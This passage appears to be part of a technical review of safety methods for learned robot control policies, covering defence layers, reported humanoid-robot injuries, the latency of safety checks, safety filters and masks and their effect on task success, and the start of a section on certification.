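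According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), Robey and colleagues recommend three defences: explicit written rules for the AI model, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes safety information. The written rules and the training depend on the model's judgment, which failed in the film-dialogue test. Barez calls for layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter. These would prevent an arm from hitting someone, but they wouldn't protect the hand under the kettle, because the arm never enters the zone.

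Some researchers have a model write the safety rules while the robot is operating. Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, note that the same hallway may call for different behaviour when crowded, when empty and during an emergency. Their system, CORE, works out the appropriate limits without a map or a list of rules for that building. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a similar system, RoboGuard, in which a language model turns general safety rules into temporal-logic formulas for the current scene. An automaton then checks the robot's plan against these formulas.

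When a model writes safety rules for each scene, a danger is less likely to go without a rule, but the guarantees then depend on how well the model translates dangers into formulas. If it writes a formula about the knife on the counter and overlooks the kettle, the automaton will approve a plan that satisfies the formula even if the kettle makes that plan dangerous. Kim, Chen and colleagues observe that classical robot safety often assumes engineers can define the constraints in advance. Such fixed rules are cruder than rules written for the scene, but an assessor can read them before anyone switches on the robot.

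### Injuries and near misses

The clearest reports of injuries from 2025 and 2026 involve humanoid robots at public shows and tests. None establishes that a policy that outputs action tokens, or any VLA, produced the harmful movement.

In the best-documented case, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China. The boy had leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick, according to *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), an *Asia Business Daily* article that cites the Yonhap news agency. He was reportedly not seriously hurt. Lim describes such shows as displays of programmed moves, so constrained decoding would have had no action tokens to constrain. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), apparently about the same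 incident, reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended".

If so, no component failed, but the system lacked a rule about people. A scanner that blocked the kick when someone came within reach could have prevented the injury, provided it acted before the kick began, because a robot that stops in the middle of a spin may fall on the child. A fence would have been more reliable than blocking or stopping the kick. A force limit would have had to be low enough for children. Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 N and cites experts who say that this can cause young children severe pain and sometimes damage internal organs.

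Lim mentions two other incidents. In March, a G1 dancing at a festival in Shanxi Province swung its arm and injured a child, which the same separation rule or fence could have prevented. At a "Robot Olympics" in China, a robot left its track and hit a spectator. An independent limit on the robot's measured position could have stopped it at the edge of the track, if that measurement was still accurate. Otherwise, stopping it would have required a physical barrier.

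The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records an injury during development. The entry is from the OECD's AI incident monitor, which is based on news reports and does not represent the organisation's official view. A separation monitor could have prevented the injury by blocking the kick while the engineer was in range, and so could a test procedure that required everyone to stand clear.

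Another entry, the OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), reports an allegation, not an injury. A former engineer at the American robot company Figure AI says the company fired him after he warned that its humanoids could exert enough force to fracture a skull. If he is right about the force, the relevant protection is an independent limit on speed and force.

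A learned system has also reportedly worked without known injuries. The OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* (2026) reports that Figure's humanoids, using the company's Helix-02 AI system, sorted more than 10,000 packages during a live stream, with occasional pauses because of errors. This is useful evidence of reliability, but estimating the risk to people would require knowing how often someone came within the robots' reach.

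Official accident records don't yet allow a comparison of learned policies with conventional robots. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Accident Search Results* for the word "robot" include the death of a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024. The one-line descriptions give the injury but not the software controlling the robot. The search also returns a worker who died of natural causes, so counting the results would overstate the danger. To find out which condition failed, an investigator would need the robot's own records of the tokens, the decoded command and the estimated positions, as well as its safety controller's log.

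## Whether the safety check arrives in time

A correct safety check can still come too late. Suppose that someone reaches towards a moving robot arm. Up to four delays separate the reach from the moment the arm stops:

- perception, in which a sensor and its software detect the hand and work out where it is
- the safety computation, in which a program decides whether the current command is still acceptable
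- policy inference, if the robot relies on its policy to react
- stopping, in which the motors and brakes bring the arm to rest

Each delay increases the distance the robot must keep from people. In the earlier separation example, the robot moved at 1 m/s and the person at 1.6 m/s, so the gap closed at 2.6 m/s until braking began. Every extra tenth of a second before braking adds 26 cm. A correction that takes a third of a millisecond adds about 1 mm, while waiting one second for a policy adds 2.6 m, which is more than most robot arms can reach.

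### How long the policy takes

A token-by-token policy runs its language model once for every token, so longer outputs take longer. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) timed 19 model configurations on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer used on robots. Each token took 20 to 52 ms. VLA-0, a policy that writes its movements as decimal numbers, generates 208 tokens per run, which would take 4 to 11 seconds at those speeds. In policies with flow-matching heads, each step took 4 to 107 ms, but a run typically needs only about ten steps. The number of passes through the network affected total time more than model size did.

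The simulated arm in LIBERO takes 20 commands a second, or one every 50 ms. Only 10 of the 19 configurations could keep up with this rate on the Jetson. Flow-matching policies can keep up by producing long chunks of commands. A run that takes 400 ms is fast enough if it produces at least eight commands, but the robot then acts for longer based on each image.

*AdaVLA* (2026) reports run times for π0.5, which has a flow-matching head, on a Jetson AGX Orin. Processing the images and instruction took 387 ms and the ten flow-matching steps took 558 ms, so a single run took almost a second.

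Better hardware shortens this considerably. For the similar model π0, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) gives 19 runs a second on the newer Jetson Thor, 32 on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card and 314 on a B100, a data-centre processor. These figures exclude network delays, which would apply to a robot using a remote B100. They may also be close to the best case, since Zou, Zeng and colleagues measured only 12.5 runs a second for π0 on an RTX 4090 in *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025).

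Published speeds also differ in what they include. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 32 runs a second on an RTX 4090, timed from when the images are in the card's memory until the chunk is complete. That leaves out the time spent preparing and transferring the images, communicating with the robot and moving the arm. A safety calculation has to count all the time from when the camera takes the image until the arm stops.

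Token policies can be fast if each token encodes a whole action. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a drone policy that produces an action token in 50.65 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin. About 48 ms of that goes to processing the image and instruction, so generating the token itself takes little time.

### A robot with a slow and a fast model

Zou, Zeng and colleagues worked with a robot that has two arms and a movable torso. Its policy outputs chunks of 32 time steps with 29 numbers per step, or 928 numbers per chunk. With the FAST tokenizer, a chunk took 81 tokens on average and up to 205, which limited their three-billion-parameter model to 0.95 runs a second on an RTX 4090. A learned codebook that always used 36 tokens per chunk raised the rate to 3.27 runs a second. The robot never completed its task with FAST, which Zou and colleagues attribute to frequent wrong tokens that caused erratic movements.

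That is still slow for a moving robot, so the system also uses a second, smaller network. The large model generates tokens and stores its internal vectors in a buffer. The small network reads the latest vectors from the buffer, combines them with new camera images and outputs continuous movements 32.3 times a second. The task was to pick up a cup, fill it with popcorn and put it back on the table. The combined system succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, the large model alone in 11 and π0 in 17.

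The large model's guidance can be up to about 0.6 s old when the small network uses it. The large model runs 3.27 times a second, so each run takes 0.31 s, and the guidance describes an image that is already that old when it arrives. The small network then uses it for another 0.31 s until the next update. With FAST tokens, the maximum age would be about 2.1 s. Zou and colleagues include such delays in training so that the small network learns to work with old guidance.

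A mask on the large model's tokens would apply a safety rule to this old scene, and it wouldn't restrict the motion directly, because the small network produces the commands. On a robot like this, a hard limit has to act on the small network's output or further downstream.

### Moving on an old image

Even a single-network policy acts on old images if it executes its chunks open loop, without using new images until the chunk ends. In the earlier barrier example, the hand was 2 cm from an obstacle, and the CBF condition let it approach at 0.2 m/s. That was safe for one 0.05 s step because the hand moved only 1 cm. A 0.5 s chunk at the same speed commands 10 cm of travel, so the hand reaches the obstacle after 0.1 s and pushes into or through it for the remaining 0.4 s.

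If the obstacle is stationary, a single check at the start of the chunk can prevent this. The filter could limit the speed to 0.04 m/s, so that the hand travels exactly 2 cm in 0.5 s. It could also plan the braking, with 0.2 m/s in the first step, 0.1 m/s in the second and so on, so that the hand never quite reaches the obstacle. Cui and colleagues' filter for whole chunks uses the second approach.

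Neither method is enough to prevent a collision if the obstacle moves unexpectedly. At 5 cm/s, the speed of the hazards in Agarwal's simulations, an obstacle covers 2.5 cm during the half-second chunk, so it would hit the hand even if the hand stood still. A filter that measures the gap at every step can make the hand retreat.

Many robots also move while the policy is computing. In the simplest arrangement, the robot finishes a chunk and waits for the next one. With asynchronous inference, it requests the next chunk early and continues with the old one in the meantime. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) counts the resulting delay in control steps:

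d = ⌈(T_VL + K · T_step) / Δt⌉

Inference takes ⌈(T_VL + K·T_step)/Δt⌉ control steps, where T_VL is the time to process the images and instruction, K is the number of flow-matching steps, T_step is the time for each of them, and Δt is the control period. For π0.5 on the Jetson AGX Orin, with a control period of 50 ms, this is (387 + 558)/50, which rounds up to 19 control steps.

The new chunk therefore arrives 0.95 s after the camera took the image it is based on. Since the following chunk takes just as long, the robot has to execute at least 19 actions from this one. When the last of them begins, the image is 1.85 s old, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s has covered almost 3 m since it was taken. Asynchronous inference removes the pauses between chunks but doesn't reduce the age of the image.

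Every method that enforces safety while the policy generates an action chunk, including token masks and corrections during denoising, can only check the chunk against the scene data available at that time. A navigation policy like SPOC is less affected because it chooses one move at a time and gets a new observation before the next.

### What each check costs

Most safety computations take far less time than the policy. The slowest in the table is the learned verifier in *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which checks a chunk of actions before the robot executes it.

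| Check | Policy in the test | Time | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues: STL rule | One navigation move at a time | About 0.01 ms per step | Locating the robot |
| Rodríguez and Sánchez: shield | Discrete walking commands | 0.095 ms per check | Turning sensor data into 20 bits |
| Hu and colleagues: CBF correction | π0.5, continuous | 0.356 ms per step | Finding and modelling the obstacle |
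| Park and colleagues: tracking and CBF correction | π0.5, continuous | 49.3 ms per step | Modelling the objects at the start |
| Sun and colleagues: learned verifier | RynnVLA-002, autoregressive | 183.9 ms per five-action chunk | Generating replacement chunks |

The first three checks are fast because they start from positions or conditions that are already known. Kapoor and colleagues' policies also choose from a short list of moves, so the program has only a few paths to evaluate. A mask for an arm with binned tokens might have to search among millions of combinations, and the time that would take can't be estimated from the 0.01 ms figure.

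Most importantly, Hu and colleagues do not report how long AEGIS takes to find and model the obstacle, which it must do before it can correct anything. AEGIS does this only at the start of an episode, when the robot can wait, beginning with a query to the vision-language model GLM-4.5V. The correction afterwards takes only 0.356 ms on average, on a computer with two RTX 4090 cards. But if someone moves the milk carton halfway through the task, AEGIS continues to protect the carton's original position.

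Repeating the query at every step would be too slow. The drone model in *LiteVLA-H* takes 150 to 165 ms, or at least three control steps, to describe a scene in a few sentences. *LiteVLA-H* therefore runs the descriptions in the background, less often than it generates action tokens.

Pre-VLA's verifier is slow because it is a large network. It takes the instruction, the camera image, the robot's state and the proposed action chunk, and predicts whether the chunk is good enough to execute. If the verifier rejects the chunk, the policy generates another, up to five in total. In LIBERO, this raised average task success from 30.8% to 37.6%, while picking a random chunk from five candidates brought no consistent gain.

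The verifier doesn't enforce a hard constraint. If it rejects all five chunks, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted score. The verifier is also off for the first 20 steps of each episode. In a separate test, it accepted 2% of the bad chunks and rejected 4.9% of the good ones. Another network had labeled the chunks by estimating how well each would serve the task, so a "bad" chunk was not necessarily dangerous.

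At 20 commands a second, five actions take 0.25 s, and one verification takes almost three quarters of that. With the replacement chunks, the average inference time per step rose from 614 to 1,098 ms. Sun and colleagues consider this generally fast enough for real-time manipulation, but the LIBERO simulation pauses while the policy computes, whereas a person near a real robot would keep moving.

Most times in the table are averages, but a safety calculation needs the longest possible time. Suppose a check usually takes 40 ms but takes 200 ms once every thousand steps. At 20 steps a second, it misses its deadline about once every 50 seconds. The robot therefore needs a rule for late answers, such as braking whenever no approved command has arrived.

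### Tracking obstacles with the policy's own attention

Park and colleagues wanted a filter that could follow moving objects without a slow query to a vision-language model. They found that the policy already contains the information needed to tell the robot's target from the obstacles.

A transformer divides an image into patches. Components called attention heads assign each patch a weight, which determines how much it contributes to the next calculation. Park and colleagues recorded all the heads of π0.5 during four episodes and looked for one whose weights fell mainly on the object the arm was about to grasp or the place where it would put it. The best was head 3 in layer 12. Their system, KNOWS, uses it as follows:

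1. At the start, an image model outlines every movable object, and the program fits an ellipsoid around each.
2. At every control step, the program updates the centre of each ellipsoid from the latest image but keeps its shape.
3. It adds up the recent attention weights on each object and divides them by the object's area in the image, so that large objects have no advantage.
4. If one object is clearly ahead, the program treats it as the target and all others as obstacles. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle.
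5. A CBF filter corrects the command for the hand.

Reading the weights takes only 0.8 ms because the policy has already done most of the calculation. The policy runs once every eight actions, so new weights arrive about every 0.4 s. The object positions, however, change at every step.

To test the filter, Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. Each obstacle travelled in a straight line for 1.5 s and then stopped. They compared KNOWS with a filter modelled on AEGIS. The AEGIS-style filter received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start but never updated it. The table shows percentages of episodes, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

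| | No filter | Position fixed at start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, still obstacle | 82.3 | 20.8 | 27.4 |
| Success without collision, still obstacle | 15.8 | 59.4 | 56.8 |
| Collision, moving obstacle | 76.3 | 70.8 | 26.9 |
| Success without collision, moving obstacle | 21.4 | 25.5 | 55.8 |

With a moving obstacle, the fixed filter was hardly better than no filter, even though it started with perfect information. KNOWS collided about equally often in both conditions. Its 27% collision rate is still far too high for use near people. Park and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to tracking errors, the unprotected arm and the separate controller that converts hand commands into joint movements. They call their distance measure a practical margin rather than a formal certificate.

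The timing is also tight. The filter takes 49.3 ms on average, so some steps probably exceed the 50 ms available. The policy takes another 243 ms per chunk, or about 30 ms per action. Park and colleagues ran the policy and the filter on separate graphics cards. Running them one after the other on a single processor would take about 80 ms per step, limiting the robot to 12 or 13 steps a second.

Using the policy's attention also makes the filter less independent of the policy. If the policy mistakes a person's hand for the object it should grasp, its attention will probably fall on the hand. A filter that tracked the hand like any other object would then classify it as the target and stop protecting it. A separate detector for people should therefore override the attention reading.

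### When a judgement gets old

Some judgements will remain slow, such as whether an object in the robot's path is a box or someone's hand. If the safety filter treats every such object as a hand, the robot will stop for every box. If the filter uses the latest classification until the next one arrives, it may keep only a narrow margin around a hand that has just appeared where the box was.

A compromise is to widen the margin as the answer ages. Let p be the estimated probability that the object is a hand. After an answer, p starts at p₁ and moves back towards a cautious value p₀:

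p(t) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) · e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the age of the answer, and τ sets how quickly its influence fades. Suppose the robot keeps a margin of 2 cm plus p times 10 cm. With p₁ = 0.1 after the answer "box", p₀ = 0.8 and τ = 1 s, the margin is 3 cm at first, 5.8 cm after half a second and 9.1 cm after two seconds. A new answer of "box" reduces the margin again, so the robot can pass.

The image's age has to count from when the camera took it. If the model takes half a second to answer, the margin should already be 5.8 cm when the answer arrives. A program that starts counting only then would use 3 cm, which is too small if a hand entered during the computation.

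Even with correct timing, the margin grows only gradually, but a hand can arrive suddenly. If a hand appears just after the camera photographs the box, the answer "box" still arrives half a second later and sets the margin to 5.8 cm, although the same formula gives 12 cm for a hand. The robot therefore also needs a fast check that detects when an object has moved or changed shape and resets p to the cautious value. This check doesn't have to recognize a hand, so a simple distance sensor may be enough.

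### Which checks must run at the control rate

Any check on a quantity that can change dangerously within one chunk has to run at every control step. These quantities include the distance to people and moving objects, and the robot's position and speed. The measurements also have to be new, because recalculating a CBF 20 times a second with an old obstacle position achieves little, as happened with the fixed filter.

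Limits on contact force need an even faster response. In the earlier spring model of an impact, the force peaks after (π/2)√(m/k). With a mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, that is 20 ms at any impact speed. A check that runs every 50 ms could miss the peak. Cao and colleagues' controller runs every 4 ms, so it can respond about five times before the peak, but the motors also need time to act, so limiting the speed before contact is more reliable.

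Other checks can run once per chunk or less often. A mask that enforces a valid token format or the order of surgical steps doesn't depend on where people are from one moment to the next. A whole-chunk filter can plan a path around furniture. A vision-language model can run in the background to identify objects, as long as the robot treats unidentified objects cautiously and old answers expire. But for a policy that outputs chunks, none of these should be the last check before the motors when people are nearby.

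Faster checks also don't shorten the robot's braking time. In the separation example, the robot needed 0.89 m before margins, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a braking time of 0.3 s. Eliminating the reaction time would save 0.26 m. The other 0.63 m comes from braking, and reducing it requires a slower robot, a lighter one or stronger brakes.

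## Whether the robot can still finish its task

Any safety method can stop a robot from finishing its task, and supporters of different approaches disagree about how often this happens. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a hard mask can lower task success but expect it to do so less than a filter would. Hu and colleagues see safety as a precondition for success in a cluttered scene, because a robot that knocks things over will often fail to finish. Engineers who rely on a safety envelope accept extra stops in return for a limit they can verify.

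An intervention can ruin a task in two ways. It can allow a move that breaks no rule but leaves the robot where it won't finish safely. It can also push the robot into a situation unlike its training data, where the policy's next actions are unreliable.

### Safe moves that lead to dead ends

Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug from the kitchen, and a forbidden area blocks the direct route. Turning into a side room breaks no rule, so a mask that checks only the next step allows it. Once inside, the robot may keep trying to drive through the wall towards the kitchen until time runs out.

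Nguyen and colleagues call such a move a safe dead end. They worked out how likely each next action should be if the policy stays as it is but the robot has to finish safely:

1. Take every future that could follow from the present moment, with its probability under the policy.
2. Remove the futures that exceed the safety limit or don't complete the task, and rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to one.
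3. For each possible next action, add up the probabilities of the remaining futures that begin with it.

Leaving aside optional weights for reward and cost, the result is

q(a) = π(a) · Z(a) / Σ π(a′) · Z(a′)

Here π(a) is the policy's own probability for action a. Z(a) is the probability that the robot completes the task safely if it takes a and the policy then continues as usual. Z plays the same role as h, the earlier correction for token masks, but it also requires the robot to complete the task.

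Whether the robot can still finish its task is also harder to calculate. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues constrained household plans, the current plan and the next token fully determined the new plan, so an automaton could track the rule. But where a robot ends up after an action also depends on its motors, the floor and objects it hasn't seen yet.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the formula with four actions. The names in this table are only labels for the four cases.

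| Action | Policy | Z | After a one-step mask | Exact distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden shortcut | 59% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Dead end | 30% | 0 | 73% | 0% |
| Difficult route | 7% | 0.25 | 18% | 33% |
| Easy route | 4% | 1 | 9% | 67% |

The mask removes the shortcut, and most of the shortcut's probability moves to the dead end. If the policy then continues unaided, the robot finishes safely about 14% of the time. Choosing the action from the exact distribution raises this to 75%.

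Improving the one-step check cannot solve this. Suppose that in each of two buildings, a left and a right turn look equally safe and the policy rates them equally. Only the left turn leads to the goal in one building, and only the right turn does in the other. A rule that uses only the policy's probabilities and the safety of the next step must choose the same way in both buildings, so it succeeds half the time on average, whereas choosing by Z succeeds every time.

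A Z of zero means that this policy will not finish safely, although another controller might. The look-ahead that Yüksel and Aksaray added to masking instead tests whether a second policy could still satisfy the rule, so a move can pass their test even if the original policy will never complete its task.

### A practical approximation

One could estimate Z by simulating futures for each action, but this may take many simulations. Suppose there are three candidates, each with at least a 25% chance of a safe finish, and the best candidate's π · Z is twice that of the next best. Nguyen and colleagues' formula gives about 1,500 simulated futures per candidate as enough to pick the best one with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula gives a sufficient number rather than the minimum.

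Their practical method, VICS-G, doesn't simulate anything. They tested it on versions of SafeVLA, which choose one of 20 discrete actions at a time. The policy first picks an action as usual. A gate lets it through unless it repeats an action that has just failed or led to a collision, ends the task too early, or breaks an explicit prohibition. If the gate objects, the program compares the policy's choice with its 12 most probable actions, removes those that fail further checks, and ranks the rest by

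score = log π(a) + m(a) + 0.1 · z(a)

The term m(a) is lower for actions that seem risky given recent costs and failures. z(a) is a rough substitute for log Z, calculated from the type of action and the last five moves. If the robot has driven forward in three of those moves and the last attempt failed, z is −7.75 for driving forward again and 0.35 for a turn it hasn't tried. Multiplied by 0.1, this difference favours the turn by a factor of about 2.2.

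The table shows results for three tasks in Safety-CHORES, the simulated benchmark used to test SafeVLA. The "task" policies were trained only to complete the task, while the "safe" policies were also trained for safety. Cost is the average per episode.

| Task and policy | Success, unmodified | Success, VICS-G | Cost, unmodified | Cost, VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, task | 89.4% | 89.4% | 1.66 | 1.63 |
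| Pick up, safe | 92.5% | 93.1% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Find, task | 78.0% | 75.5% | 7.97 | 3.39 |
| Find, safe | 85.0% | 85.0% | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| Fetch, task | 48.8% | 51.2% | 15.05 | 10.78 |
| Fetch, safe | 57.0% | 55.8% | 3.47 | 3.01 |

Cost fell in all six settings, by between 1.9% and 57.5%, and success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified policy.

VICS-G still doesn't enforce a hard constraint. Its gate reacts mainly to recent failures, so it can accept an action that leads to a dead end without comparing alternatives. In the kitchen example, it would probably allow the turn into the side room and intervene only after the robot had hit the wall. If no candidate passes the checks, the robot executes the policy's original action. The theorem about recovering the best action applies only when VICS-G replaces the policy's action and its scores are accurate enough.

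The results also provide little evidence that z(a) measures future safety. When Nguyen and colleagues set its weight to zero and changed nothing else, cost did not change by a statistically clear amount in any of the six settings. In one of them, including the term lowered success by 3 points. The benefit of VICS-G may come mostly from not repeating failed moves. On the fetch task with the safe policy, a much simpler rule that switches to another type of action after a failure lowered the average cost from 3.63 to 3.06, compared with 3.15 for VICS-G. But when the researchers added random errors to the robot's movements, the simple rule hardly helped, while VICS-G still reduced the cost by 7%.

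They also tried limited real look-ahead. Once per episode, the program simulated four futures for each of up to three actions and chose the action that most often led to finishing the task without any cost. Finishes without any cost rose from 48 to 52 out of 172 episodes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A trained network might estimate Z faster, but Bolla's experiments on a related problem are discouraging. Bolla trained networks to predict whether a candidate chunk from π0.5 would break a safety rule within half a second. Given one safe and one unsafe candidate from different moments, the best networks identified the unsafe one 86% of the time. When both candidates came from the same moment, the rate was only 55% to 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks had learned to recognize dangerous situations but not to tell which movement would avoid the danger. One reason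 may be that only 1,641 of the 46,202 training situations contained both safe and unsafe candidates.

### When a correction leads somewhere unfamiliar

A task can fail even when the robot has a safe way to finish. Suppose a filter makes the hand pass over a milk carton, but the hand stayed close to the table in every training demonstration. The cameras now show a view unlike the policy's training data, a problem called distribution shift, and the policy's next commands may make no sense. Hu and colleagues saw this with their safety filter, AEGIS. The hand sometimes avoided the obstacle but ended up unusually high and never returned to the target.

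A token mask can cause the same problem. It keeps the model's history accurate, but the place the robot reaches may still be unfamiliar.

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) measured how safety filters affected task success on a real arm that put red blocks into a box while a person took the green ones. They used a diffusion policy, which, like flow matching, turns random noise into a chunk of continuous commands. The policy succeeded in 77% of 30 trials without a filter and 43% with a control barrier function (CBF) filter. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, average success was 70% without a filter and 4% with the CBF filter. Plots of the real arm's path show that the filter often pushed the hand outside the region covered by the demonstrations. *PC-Diffuser* (2026), which presents a safety method for diffusion-based path planners,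 also warns that filters acting on one step at a time can fail to account for the longer plan.

Römer and colleagues instead let the robot change its speed but not its path. Their program calculates a smooth path through the positions in the policy's chunk. At every safety step, a Simplex-style monitor checks whether the robot could still brake along that path before a person could reach it, and stops the robot if not. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing or stopping the robot doesn't give the policy unfamiliar inputs.

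With this method, the robot succeeded at sorting 80% of the time. The real arm was also tested on four combinations of policy and task, one of which used a small VLA with flow matching. Average success across the four was 79% without the method and 80% with it. Every trial without the method broke a safety limit at some point, and no trial with it did.

Braking works in these tasks because the person eventually moves away. If a milk carton is in the path, the robot will wait in front of it indefinitely. To get past, it has to leave the path and still be able to continue the task afterwards.

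### Training for the filter's corrections

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tried to prepare policies for such detours. Their method, InteR-VLA, changes the demonstrations rather than the filter. If people show the robot several ways to complete a task, a correction is more likely to put it in a state that the demonstrations cover.

They measure the mismatch between two sets of experience by comparing how often the robot visits each state:

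TV(p, q) = ∫ |p(s) − q(s)| ds

For example, suppose ordinary demonstrations always follow the direct path, while a robot with a filter spends half its time on that path and half above it. The mismatch is |1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5| = 1. Now add varied demonstrations that spend 40% of their time on the direct path and 60% above it. If these make up three quarters of the data, 55% of the time in the combined data is spent on the direct path and 45% above it, and the mismatch falls to 0.1.

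Huang and colleagues prove that adding demonstrations always reduces the mismatch if the new demonstrations alone match the filtered robot's experience better than the ordinary ones do. But a developer can't check this condition in advance, because the states a filtered robot visits depend on the policy, the filter and the scene. The proof also treats those states as fixed, although retraining the policy will change which ones the robot visits. A smaller mismatch doesn't guarantee that the task succeeds either, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

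The researchers used a Franka Panda arm with two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every test. They trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, neither of which generates its actions token by token, and used the same kind of filter as AEGIS. For each task, all policies learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 others of one type:

- **Ordinary:** the direct path, with obstacles nearby but not in the way
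- **Varied:** curved paths and paths shifted to the left or right, with nothing blocking the way
- **Avoidance:** paths above, to the left and to the right of an obstacle that blocked the way

The table shows how often the robot completed the task without a collision in 20 trials.

| Policy and task | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied, filter | Avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
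| π0.5, sponge | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

None of the 240 trials with a filter contained a collision, so the large differences between the last three columns come entirely from the training data. In further tests, variety appeared to matter more than quantity. Success rose as the demonstrators used more ways around the obstacle, with the total number of demonstrations fixed. With 50 extra demonstrations of either kind instead of 150, π0.5 still completed the sponge task safely in at least half of the trials. Some of the skill also transferred between tasks. After training on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary demonstrations with the drawer, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials.

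The advantage also held for obstacles of new sizes, types and positions. In the hardest tests, with two obstacles at once or an unfamiliar bent object, the new policies finished the task safely in at least 55% of trials, compared with 5% or less for policies trained the ordinary way.

π0.5 still needed the filter after training on the demonstrations. Without the filter, it avoided collisions in 80% of sponge-task trials after varied training and 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures dropped to 50% and 35%.

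These results weaken one of the main arguments for filters, that they need no retraining. The filter prevented collisions without retraining, but π0.5 then almost never finished its task. Recording 150 extra demonstrations per task is still much less demanding than running the millions of practice steps that SafeVLA needed, and if the demonstrations are varied, the developer doesn't need to know the obstacle in advance. Huang and colleagues didn't test a policy that outputs action tokens, but such a policy also learns from demonstrations, so extra ones would probably help it too.

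### Why some interventions help and others hurt

Safety interventions lowered task success in some experiments and raised it in others. In this table, "safe success" means completing the task without breaking a safety rule. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage without the intervention, then with it.

| Intervention | Policy and setting | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues: hard mask | Discrete moves, simulated homes | 81 → 73 | 57–76 → 73 |
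| Hu and colleagues: CBF filter | π0.5, simulated clutter | 58 → 68 | – |
| Bolla: simulated look-ahead | π0.5, long simulated tasks | 88 → 83 | 62 → 82 |
| Römer and colleagues: braking | Diffusion, real sorting | 77 → 80 | 0 → 80 |
| Huang and colleagues: CBF filter | π0.5 with ordinary training, real drawer | 45 → 5 | 0 → 5 |
| Huang and colleagues: CBF filter | GR00T N1.5 with ordinary training, real sponge | 35 → 40 | 0 → 40 |

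Much of the difference in task success depends on whether breaking the rule also harms the task. Kapoor and colleagues placed their forbidden regions at random, and driving through one had no physical effect, so the mask could only remove routes. In Hu and colleagues' cluttered scenes, collisions caused failures, so preventing them helped the robot finish its task.

Finishing the task also depends on whether the policy can continue after a detour. Hu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both put obstacles in front of π0.5 and used similar filters, but success rose in Hu and colleagues' tests and collapsed in Huang and colleagues'. This may be because Huang and colleagues' obstacle always blocked the direct path, whereas in half of the simulated benchmark's scenarios the obstacle was beside the target. The results for GR00T N1.5 show that two policies can respond quite differently to the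 same filter and training data.

The choice of replacement movement has a smaller effect. In the long tasks, Bolla's full method lowered π0.5's success by 5 points. A version that lifted the hand without first trying the policy's other movements was almost as safe but lowered success by 7 points. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that a safety method should use the policy's other options where it can. With π0-FAST, which outputs action tokens, the full method changed task success by less than 3 points on either suite.

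### Reporting success and violations together

Success rates alone can hide dangerous behaviour. Without a filter, GR00T N1.5 closed the drawer in 70% of Huang and colleagues' trials and hit the obstacle in all of them.

A low number of violations can be just as misleading, because a robot that stops early has less time to break a rule. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' episodes, the robot had to find an apple. The unmodified policy repeatedly drove into an obstruction and failed, with a cost of 23. VICS-G found the apple with a cost of 11. A decoder based on Kapoor and colleagues' soft weights had the lowest cost, 3, but it ended the episode early without finding the apple.

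A decoder can lower the average safety cost without increasing the number of tasks the robot completes safely. In one set of 172 simulated fetch tasks, the soft decoder reduced the average safety cost from 4.05 to 1.44, but the success rate fell from 57% to 40%. The robot completed 49 tasks without any safety cost, the same number as without the decoder.

Separate averages for success and safety don't show how often a robot achieves both in the same episode. Kapoor and colleagues' unmodified policies succeeded in 81% of episodes and kept the rule in 76%, so they did both in somewhere between 57% and 76%. With the hard mask, the policies never broke the rule, so their 73% success rate was also their rate of safe success. The mask may therefore have raised safe success by as much as 16 points or lowered it by as much as 3, even though it lowered overall success by 8.

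## Whether such a robot can be certified

Collision rates from experiments help developers compare safety methods, but they play only a small part in certification. An assessor, often from a testing organisation such as TÜV Rheinland, examines specific safety functions rather than everything the robot might do. For the arm in the earlier separation example, one function might be to stop the arm within 0.4 s of a person entering the protective field and keep it stopped until someone resets it.

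The manufacturer has to show how reliable the function is and what happens if one of its parts breaks.

### What an assessor examines

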